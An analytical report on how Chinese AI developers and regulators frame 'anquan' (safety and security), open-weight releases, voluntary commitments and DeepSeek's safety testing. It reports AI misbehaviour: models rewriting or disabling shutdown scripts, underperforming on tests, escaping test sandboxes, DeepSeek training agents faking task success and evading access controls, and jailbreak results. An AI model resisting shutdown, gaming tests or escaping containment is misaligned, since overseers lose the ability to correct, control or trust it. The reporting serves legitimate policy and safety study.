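# How Chinese frontier AI developers frame safety, security and catastrophic risk when they release models

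## China's frontier developers and how they release models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the best available. Chinese companies build many of these models and often publish them as files that anyone can download. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese laboratories release models this way. The leading American companies mostly do not. A downloadable model is cheap to use and easy to adapt, but its maker no longer controls it. Outsiders disagree about how seriously Chinese developers take this loss of control, and the Chinese word anquan (安全) adds to the confusion because it means both safety and security.

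### The developers

Nine companies matter most. Four of them, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, were large internet businesses long before they built language models. Alibaba began in online shopping and is now also a major cloud provider. Its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models, now usually called Hy. Baidu runs a search engine and makes Ernie. ByteDance is the parent company of TikTok. Its models are built by Seed, a team it set up in 2023 that reports directly to the chief executive and the founder.

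The remaining five are younger companies whose only business is AI. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund and became famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of field notes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes DeepSeek as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models; many reports still use its old name. MiniMax and StepFun, both based in Shanghai, build models for video and speech as well as text.

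The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also come up often. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute that trains its own open-weight models, InternLM, and tests models for danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the laboratory's assessment of frontier risks. Graylin and colleagues rate it as perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but found little public evidence that it can make Alibaba or DeepSeek hand over a model before launch, or that its findings automatically affect a regulator's decision. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might judge. Concordia AI, an independent safety organisation in Beijing, tests other organisations' models and wrote the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with the Shanghai laboratory.

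### Open weights and access through a company's servers

Training a model means adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the model gives useful answers. The company can then keep the weights on its own servers and let people use the model through a website or an API, a connection that lets other programs use it. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone with enough computing power can run the model and change it. Chinese announcements usually call this "open source", using the term slightly loosely, since a fully open-source model would normally also come with its training data, complete code and training process (Lv, 2026, *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*).

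The choice to release weights matters for safety because a company exercises most of its control on its servers, where it can filter requests, close a suspicious account, retrain the model or switch it off. Released weights don't include those filters, as Liu (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. They do retain the behavior the developer trained into the model, such as refusing to help with weapons, but a user can weaken such refusals with further training.

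A developer also cannot take back a release. It can delete the original files, but copies that people have already downloaded will keep working, and many will have been modified into new models. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If a tester finds a dangerous ability six months after publication, the developer can warn people and publish a safer version, but it cannot make anyone switch.

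Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. That cost shuts out a lone amateur but is unlikely to stop a state.

The same cost has divided the laboratories over how large an open model should be. By spring 2026, some thought it a waste to publish models above about a trillion parameters, because almost nobody could run them locally, and preferred to sell access to them. Others thought they needed to release an open model that large to be taken seriously. Moonshot has gone furthest, publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. The People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called it the largest open model in the world.

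Within a year, Alibaba has kept some of its top models closed and opened another. It offered the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. On 13 August, it published a Qwen 3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, the first it had opened from its top "Max" tier. In November it kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised smaller open versions. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* reported that the preview came only with a monthly subscription.

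The other developers fall between these positions. DeepSeek published the official version of V4 Pro on the same August day as Alibaba's release, and Z.ai has opened GLM-5.2. Tencent released a preview of Hy4 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits almost any use, and said the final weights would follow. Baidu used to keep its models closed but has opened some of its flagships, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). ByteDance opened a model called Seed-OSS in 2025 but keeps its leading models closed. MiniMax and StepFun have also published weights.

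Business considerations, rather than caution or indifference to risk, probably explain most of these decisions to release a model openly or keep it closed. Webster thinks Alibaba closed its top Qwen 3.6 model for business reasons, since a cloud provider has the servers to host customers and a strong incentive to sell them other services. Leaders of other laboratories gave Graylin and colleagues much the same explanation. Start-ups have reason to release their models openly, because they are short of chips to serve users and an open release brings them attention, investors and recruits.

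DeepSeek now explicitly considers risk when deciding how to release a model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that, under a policy published on 3 December 2026, the company will assess website and download releases separately, so a model approved for its website does not automatically qualify for download.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

People who discuss the dangers of a release may mean different events. Misuse is when someone deliberately uses a model to do harm. For example, a criminal might download a strong coding model, train away its refusals and use it to break into a hospital's network.

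In an accident, an AI system makes a mistake and causes harm that nobody intended. This matters more now that companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, because small errors compound. OhmyNews calculated that an agent that makes errors in 15% of its steps has less than a 4% chance of completing a twenty-step task without error, and that even at a 5% error rate the chance is only about 36%. If the task is to repair a production line, a single error could wreck a machine or injure someone.

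Testers look for early signs of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. In late November 2026 Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script. According to ChinaTechNews, it did so at a rate of 40% without the provider's filters and 12% with them. An attempt in a staged test is far from an actual loss of control. Still, the difference between the two rates is a particular problem for open-weight models, because someone who downloads the model runs it without the provider's filters.

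These risks can also be grouped differently. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, including China, puts accidents and loss of control together under "malfunctions". It also adds a class of systemic risks, such as effects on jobs.

### What Chinese law requires before a launch

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of public AI services, issued them with six other national bodies, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to generative AI offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion, which plainly include general chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the CAC.

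Much of this concerns the model's output, which must not encourage the overthrow of the socialist system, harm national security or undermine social stability. The Measures also forbid the promotion of terrorism, discrimination, obscenity and false information. Before launch, a provider must therefore test whether its model stays within those limits when users ask about sensitive subjects. If a service produces illegal content after launch, the provider must stop it, retrain the model where necessary and report to the authorities. Providers also have duties over training data, privacy and the labelling of synthetic images and video.

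The Measures do not require a dangerous-capability test, which checks whether a model could substantially help with something like a cyberattack or a biological weapon. This fits what Graylin and colleagues heard in July 2026 from contacts close to the regulators, who described the working definition of safety as security and information control and gave comparatively little attention to misuse of chemical and biological knowledge.

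The Measures also exempt organisations that do not offer a service to the public in China, so they barely apply to a company uploading weights to a foreign website. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian report, noted that Chinese regulation has so far mainly concerned public online services at home, and that companies treated the weights they put on international platforms as research tools.

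Webster reasons that Beijing could still have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 if it had wanted to, so officials cannot have seen those models as an unacceptable risk. They may view stronger models differently. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see policy moving towards a system in which companies release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. This system was not yet law when they wrote in August 2026.

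### The American practice

Discussions of Chinese developers nearly always compare them with American ones, usually by looking at two kinds of document. In a frontier safety framework, a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from an American group that evaluates AI models, dates the first of these to September 2023 and lists twelve. Most come from American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, a few from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, and none from China. A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a particular model, describing what it tested, what it found and which safeguards it added. Nearly all of these practices began as voluntary, although Bengio and colleagues observe that a few jurisdictions, including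 California, have started to turn some of them into law. Both documents are forms of disclosure, and a company can disclose a great deal about an unsafe model. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

### The evidence and how it can mislead

Technical papers are the most detailed source on Chinese models. They explain how a company built a model and how it scored on benchmarks, but many discuss catastrophic risk only briefly or not at all. Companies may still test for such risks without saying so. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* (2025) reported, citing one unnamed person, that DeepSeek had run tests of this kind internally without announcing them. DIGITIMES followed up the story but could not establish what the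 tests covered or when they took place. Experts told DIGITIMES that Chinese firms keep such matters quiet for fear of damaging market confidence, while American firms publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money. A company's silence is therefore weak evidence that it neglects these risks, and publishing a report is only somewhat stronger evidence that it takes care over them. Even if a company does run tests, they cannot reassure outsiders who have not seen them.

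Company posts have a different weakness, which is that any company can claim good intentions. In a public guide to its models, DeepSeek presents itself as a team that promotes technology for all "through openness, transparency, and security". Outsiders can do little with a statement like that. A detailed policy is more useful because they can later compare the company's conduct with it. Liu says at the end of a report on DeepSeek's December policy that nobody yet knows whether companies will keep their own rules when safety and commercial interest conflict.

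Interviews and speeches can be franker, but the audience matters. Zhu Wenjia, a manager of ByteDance's Seed team, said in December 2026 that the company was still considerably behind the frontier laboratories, as UDN's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐* reported. People seldom volunteer such admissions, which makes this one believable. But Zhu was speaking at a scholarship ceremony, to the kind of young researchers ByteDance would like to hire, and the company published the remarks on its own channel.

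Foreign researchers who visit the laboratories learn things that are never published, but being guests can limit what they ask. Members of one group that toured most of the leading laboratories in the spring of 2026 decided not to press their hosts about smuggled chips out of politeness. Hosts may also be sincere but badly informed. In July 2026, laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to close their models. That same month, Reuters and the Financial Times reported that the authorities were considering export restrictions on advanced models. Graylin could not tell whether the leaders had not been told, whether officials were still debating the restrictions, or whether the planned restrictions were narrower than they sounded.

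State media are useful for dates, official figures and the government's preferred line. The November article in People's Daily on Kimi K3.1 Pro reports the industry ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models and that Chinese models had led weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, for 29 weeks in a row. It clearly explains what open weights are and why businesses like them, but does not mention that people could use them to do harm.

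## One Chinese word for safety and security

In Chinese writing about AI, anquan (安全) covers more than the English pair "safety and security" suggests. It can refer to keeping people in control of a model, keeping hackers out of a company's servers, or content security, which means keeping a model's output within Chinese legal and political limits. It can also refer to the protection of the state, as in the Chinese name of the Ministry of State Security.

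Translators don't always pick the same English word for anquan. It occurs twice on the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the latest version of an official catalogue of AI risks. It becomes "safety" in the title and "security" in the name of the issuing body, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, which drafts technical standards under the CAC. When the first version came out in 2024, the American law firm Haynes Boone used "security" in its translation of the title, in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*.

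English-speaking specialists usually distinguish safety from security. Safety, as Concordia AI defined it in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), means protecting people from accidents, misuse and other harm that AI systems could cause, while security means protecting the systems from attack. Concordia writes "safety/security" where the meaning of a Chinese text is unclear. Safety and security overlap even in English, because someone who uses a model to break into a power company creates both a safety problem and a security problem. Censorship doesn't clearly fit either definition, though Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024) classed it as security. Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, told Sixth Tone that policy documents and industry papers sometimes don't make clear which meaning applies.

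The word next to 安全 (anquan) usually shows which meaning is intended. 网络安全 is cybersecurity, 数据安全 is data security, 内容安全 is content security and 国家安全 is national security. The phrase 人工智能安全 ("AI anquan") is harder to interpret on its own, so the reader has to look at the harm and the proposed remedy. If the remedy is a filter for banned topics, the phrase refers to content security. Encryption and penetration tests suggest protection from attack, and shutdown switches suggest human control over AI.

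Knowing who is speaking also helps the reader tell whether the word means safety or security. In September 2026, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for vigilance over frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. Less than two weeks later, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Wang was worried about what a model might do on its own, while Chen saw a foreign model as a threat to China.

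In some sentences, "anquan" covers both safety and security, so neither English word is quite right. For example, in version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 calls for holding the "anquan bottom line" (安全底线) against risks to the public's legal rights, the public interest, national security, and human survival and development.

### Control, inherent risks and red lines

Official writers often pair anquan with "controllable" (可控, kekong), a term that is just as broad. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, a Chinese chip is more controllable than an American one, regardless of how the model running on it behaves.

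"Loss of control" (失控, shikong) is narrower. When Xi Jinping applied it to AI in July 2026, Arcesati thought it the more interesting term and took it to mean systems running amok. It can also refer to the spread of dangerous knowledge. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, quote a TC260 warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the concern is that terrorists will obtain that knowledge.

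Chinese officials also distinguish inherent risks (内生风险, neisheng fengxian) from derivative ones (衍生风险, yansheng fengxian). Inherent risks come from flaws in the models, algorithms, data and computing equipment. Derivative risks are the effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics. TC260 puts application risks, such as misuse, between the two. English versions again vary. In the contents list of version 3.0, the same Chinese word is translated as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

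This classification divides loss of control between two categories. TC260 lists a model deceiving its testers or refusing a user's instructions as an inherent risk, and AI escaping human control altogether as a derivative risk. The two categories are in separate chapters, so a reader who checks only one will miss part of what the committee wrote about loss of control.

A red line (红线, hongxian) is something that must never happen. According to Concordia, Premier Li Qiang used the term at Davos in January 2024 for limits that AI must not cross if people are to avoid existential risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia later paired red lines with yellow lines, which serve as early warnings. Officials also talk about a bottom line (底线, dixian), which sounds similar but can commit them to less. In PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026), the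 foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun promised to hold "the bottom line of security" but did not say what would breach it.

### The December 2024 commitments

The vagueness of anquan matters most when companies use the word in promises. In December 2024, seventeen companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The industry ministry guides the alliance, and one of the ministry's research institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), serves as its secretariat.

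Seven of the nine main developers signed: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai (then Zhipu), MiniMax, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun were not among these first signatories. The other ten signatories were Huawei, Ant Group, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, 360, 01.AI, Fourth Paradigm, China Mobile and the AI arm of China Telecom. DeepSeek appears in the English list as "DeepQuest", a translation of its registered name.

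The companies made six promises:

- to set up a team for AI risk under a named leader, define "realistic safety risk baselines", and take appropriate measures when they release models openly;
- to have specialists attack their models in tests, known as red-teaming, before each release or update;
- to protect training data from tampering and users' data from leaks;
- to monitor their infrastructure, probe it for weaknesses and prepare for incidents;
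- to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries;
- to research frontier risks, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots.

They set no deadlines or penalties and appointed nobody to check.

The *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) succeeded the 2024 commitments in July 2025. It came from CnAISDA, the network that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. It sets the Chinese and English side by side and repeats most of the 2024 pledges almost word for word. The opening line of the first pledge uses anquan (安全) twice, once for the team and once for the risks it manages. In 2024, the English version used "safety" for the team and "safety and security" for the risks. In 2025, the translators wrote "security and safety" both times. They changed the English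 title in the same way, although the Chinese title still had the single word 安全.

Two other differences affect the meaning more. In Chinese, the signatories call self-discipline essential to winning 社会信任, the trust of society. The English version has "the trust of the international community", so foreigners read the promise as made to them rather than to the public. In the English pledge on data, the signatories also promise to "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", which a suspicious reader might take for censorship. In the Chinese, they promise that the model won't leak trade secrets, personal information or files that users upload.

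The successor also added a pledge on international cooperation and a promise to guard against misuse in "high-risk scenarios", which brought it closer to Western concerns about catastrophe. But it omitted the 2024 reference to uncontrollable elements in agents.

Two readers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the 2024 document. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. Singer compared the document's pledges with the Seoul Commitments, which sixteen companies from around the world, including Zhipu, made in May 2024. Both sets of companies promised red-teaming, transparency and internal safety structures, sometimes in identical language, and Singer concluded that the Seoul Commitments had directly inspired the Chinese text.

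Singer also pointed out that the Chinese companies did not promise any red lines, which are central to the Seoul Commitments. The Seoul signatories agreed that in the extreme they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Singer suspected that red lines looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted AI to lift the economy.

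Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and political language, called this convergence imaginary. Colville cited standards for generative AI that the CAC released in March 2025, with input from 10 of the 17 signatories. The standards require developers to guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list, and to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. According to one set of sample questions, which its sellers marketed as a supplement to the standards, a model should recognise that advocating human rights can threaten state power.

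Colville then asked the models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and a DeepSeek model offered only statements about the government's efforts to preserve the culture. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some programmes and also praised official initiatives. Colville takes these answers to show that the signatories' idea of anquan puts the regime's political security first.

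The six pledges don't directly support either reading. Colville's fits poorly because they don't mention socialist values, social stability or national security. Singer's has a similar problem, since they also omit biological weapons, mass casualties and any level of ability at which a company would stop. Singer wrote that both groups promised red-teaming to find "severe threats", but the Chinese companies promised to give priority to general reasoning and to performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law. Their closest reference to a catastrophe was the phrase about uncontrollable elements, in a list that began with bias.

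The companies agreed to look for dangers but didn't specify which ones. Singer interprets the pledge in light of Seoul, and Colville in light of the March standards. Colville's reading is the better guide to what companies must do, because filing with the CAC is compulsory and the pledge is voluntary. But the content rules were already in force when the companies signed, so if the pledge were only about political control, its promises on infrastructure, agents and open releases would be hard to explain. Singer is right that the two industries agreed on how a careful company should organise itself, though this is far from agreement about catastrophic risk. It still has some value, especially since Singer notes that an earlier pledge by the same alliance laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

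### What CAICT tests

CAICT also assesses models, and its 2026 programme illustrates how much Chinese evaluators include under anquan. Companies register, CAICT runs the tests in June and July, and participants receive certificates. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, Ding, who often translates anquan as "safety/security", picked out an example from each of the programme's five categories.

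| Category of anquan | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Internal to the AI | Safety and security of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of a platform for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
| Security work that uses AI | Automation tests for agents |
| AI infrastructure | "AI coding autonomy rate" |

In the last example, "autonomy" could mean either AI that writes code unaided or independence from foreign suppliers. The second meaning would make the example a test of controllability in the industrial sense.

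In earlier results too, politically sensitive reasoning, successful attempts to trick a model and endless loops all counted as failures of anquan. In July 2025, CAICT published assessments of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Working with Ant Group, it also found that 6% of the reasoning processes it examined in DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories, which it called a new content security risk. Another Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to trick it. CAICT's report also included a Peking University finding that a short prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make R1 reason endlessly.

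None of these examples concerns weapons of mass destruction or an AI system that people cannot stop, but some Chinese evaluators do test for such risks. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that tests across CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence covered risks ranging from output that harms China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though they could not always judge the tests' quality. An outsider can therefore learn little from an anquan certificate without knowing which test was used.

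### Catastrophic risk in the Governance Framework

The clearest official statement of what AI anquan includes is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has updated every September since 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes these updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy. The framework's treatment of catastrophic risk (灾难性风险, zainanxing fengxian) has become steadily more concrete.

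The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), came out on 9 September 2024. It mostly dealt with technical flaws and risks in use, but it also included one longer-term scenario. According to The Standard, the framework could not rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

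Version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Sheehan and Singer thought its treatment of weapons was perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training a modern model inevitably gives it knowledge with military uses. TC260 recommended removing sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training sets, and suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important changes.

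According to Sheehan and Singer, Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models. It warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The only remedy it proposed was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next.

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework's opening statement of principles now names catastrophic risk and calls for work on shared norms to deal with it. The same sentence calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务).

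The drafters also no longer treat loss of control as purely a future risk. They cite industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately did worse on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. They also warn that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people may not be able to foresee or control where this leads.

They criticise open models more bluntly than before, saying that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. They criticise closed models too, because the developer alone decides the rules and outsiders can hardly audit them.

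But the catalogue also covers a wider range of risks than it used to. In the chapter on inherent risks, TC260 lists export controls by "individual countries" that cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews found ideological security, cognitive warfare, threats to cultural diversity and limits on carbon emissions elsewhere in the document. Catastrophic risk is covered in more detail each year, but it appears alongside complaints about American trade policy.

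None of the three versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), called the framework a yardstick (标尺) that regulators can measure companies against. It can quickly turn into firmer rules. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory standard for the safety of agents. For now, ignoring the framework's passages on catastrophic risk breaks no law, though a company can lose its right to operate if it ignores the content rules.

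### Misunderstanding or different priorities

English speakers have not kept safety and security neatly apart either. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* called Britain's institute the AI Safety Institute in May 2024, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A Chinese translator could have left the name unchanged, because the same Chinese word covers both. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that uses neither word. The British institute's new name is also a poor guide to its work. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the institute's test sandbox, which most English-speaking researchers would call a safety problem.

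Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The framework mostly supports this. It lists deceptive models, leaked databases and illegal posts separately, even though Chinese has one word for both safety and security. Socialist values would rank no lower on the CAC's list of 31 risks if Chinese had a word for each.

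The ambiguity does more harm in short documents that don't list the dangers they cover. Singer and Colville both know Chinese AI policy well, yet they disagreed about what seventeen companies had promised. Governments could misunderstand each other in the same way, on a larger scale. If the US and China agreed to cooperate on AI anquan, American officials might expect to discuss runaway agents while Chinese officials raised chip exports, and both would be using the word correctly.

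A developer releasing a model can likewise truthfully say that the model passed anquan testing even if the tests covered only political content and leaks of user data. To judge how reassuring that is, a reader needs to know whether anyone also tested the model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

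## DeepSeek: from R1 to warnings about untrustworthy agents

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other companies promised to tell the public what risks their models carry. A month later, DeepSeek released R1. It published the weights under a permissive licence, along with a technical paper that explained how it had trained the model to reason. The paper had no section on safety. DeepSeek mentioned the subject only in passing, when it reported that rewarding R1 for harmless answers late in training had made the model refuse some questions and score lower on a Chinese test of factual knowledge.

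Early worries abroad were mostly about data and national security. Fortune (2025) reported within days that the US National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek's implications and that Italy's data-protection authority was examining its use of data. By April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study by outside researchers, had reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests. This did not surprise the researchers, since R1 had not had extensive safety training. R1 could also write prompts that tricked other models, and R1 itself, into giving harmful answers. The researchers found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3, an earlier DeepSeek model built on the same base.

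### The safety report in Nature

DeepSeek published its own safety results in September 2025, when Nature printed a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) with a new ethics statement and a long safety report. The weights had been public for eight months by then. At least some of the testing took place after the launch, since the researchers took scores from a public leaderboard in April 2025 and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did not exist in January. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its models.

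On DeepSeek's own service, R1 runs behind an external filter. Software first compares each query with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, the software sends the exchange to V3 with eleven safety standards, and V3 judges whether to withdraw the answer. The standards cover weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking, but also "local policies", ways around network restrictions, and predictions of earthquakes or stock market crashes. The list reflects the broad sense of anquan, which includes both content security and protection from serious harm.

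The researchers first tested R1 on six public benchmarks. With the filter, it averaged 95.0 out of 100, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Without the filter, the average fell to 85.9, entirely because R1's score on one benchmark, HarmBench, dropped from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek attributed R1's weakness on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics.

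The company's own test was more revealing. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese on each of 28 topics, from terrorism and drug-making to academic cheating and marital fidelity. They translated these into English, for a total of 1,120 questions in the two languages. They combined questions from this set with 2,232 jailbreak templates, which are wordings designed to trick a model into answering questions it would otherwise refuse, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the responses.

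| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
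| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |

Guo and colleagues concluded that R1's inherent safety was moderate, comparable to GPT-4o's, and that the filter raised it to a "superior standard". The comparison with GPT-4o is fair for plain questions and for a version of the test in 50 languages, where unfiltered R1 scored 74.2% and GPT-4o 75.2%. But it is badly wrong for jailbreaks, where R1 gave unsafe answers almost three times as often as GPT-4o.

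Some of that gap may come from how DeepSeek set up the comparison, since the other companies' results include any filters they use. V3 is the better comparison because it shares R1's base model and also ran without a filter. Jailbreaks produced unsafe answers from V3 only 36% of the time, which supports the outside researchers' suspicion that training R1 to reason had made it less safe.

DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that the model's better reasoning made such plans more workable. It also acknowledged that open weights come without the filter and that further training can remove the model's refusals. It advised developers to build a similar filter, and printed the instructions it gives V3 so that others could adapt them. That helps a business that wants to run a safe chatbot, but it does nothing about a person who downloads R1 to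 misuse it.

All of these tests measured how willingly R1 answered. DeepSeek did not report how much the answers would help someone trying to make a weapon, or how R1 behaved as an agent. US government testers tried it as an agent in 2025. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, R1 tried to send two-factor login codes in 37% of tests in which an attacker attempted to hijack it, compared with 4% for American models.

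### V4 and the agents that DeepSeek does not trust

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. The following month, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) found that V4-Pro's built-in safeguards were brittle under adversarial testing on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The weakness DeepSeek had described in R1 evidently persisted in V4-Pro.

DeepSeek also first mentioned DSec, the platform on which it trains its agents, in the V4 technical report, according to 智东西's *梁文锋署名！DeepSeek最新论文公开，交出Agent训练“焚决”* (2026). *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) described the platform in full in September. The last of the paper's more than 130 authors is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive.

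An agent learns by attempting tasks, such as repairing a program, and receiving a score for each attempt. It works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep its actions from affecting anything else. One unit of DSec runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, and a single training job can request 32,000 at once. Most of the paper is about making them fast and cheap to run. The sentence that drew attention abroad, "Agent execution is untrustworthy", is the sixth item in a list of seven conditions the engineers had to design for. The fifth is the wide variety of software environments, and the seventh is that training jobs get interrupted.

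Huang and colleagues report that agents looked for answers in places they were not supposed to use, both inside and outside the sandbox, so they could appear to pass tasks they had not really done. After DeepSeek tightened access, one agent tried to get around the new controls and damaged a file system badly enough to shut it down. Huang and colleagues also describe accidents, such as an agent in a hacking exercise that attacked and crashed the machine it was working from instead of the intended target.

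DeepSeek mainly proposes limiting what an agent can reach. It restricts access to files and internal channels even when an agent has full administrator rights inside its sandbox, and it decides for each task which outside services the agent may use. It also keeps the sandboxes on a separate network from its trusted training servers, with a single guarded route between them. Its engineers monitor for new problems and tighten the system as models improve.

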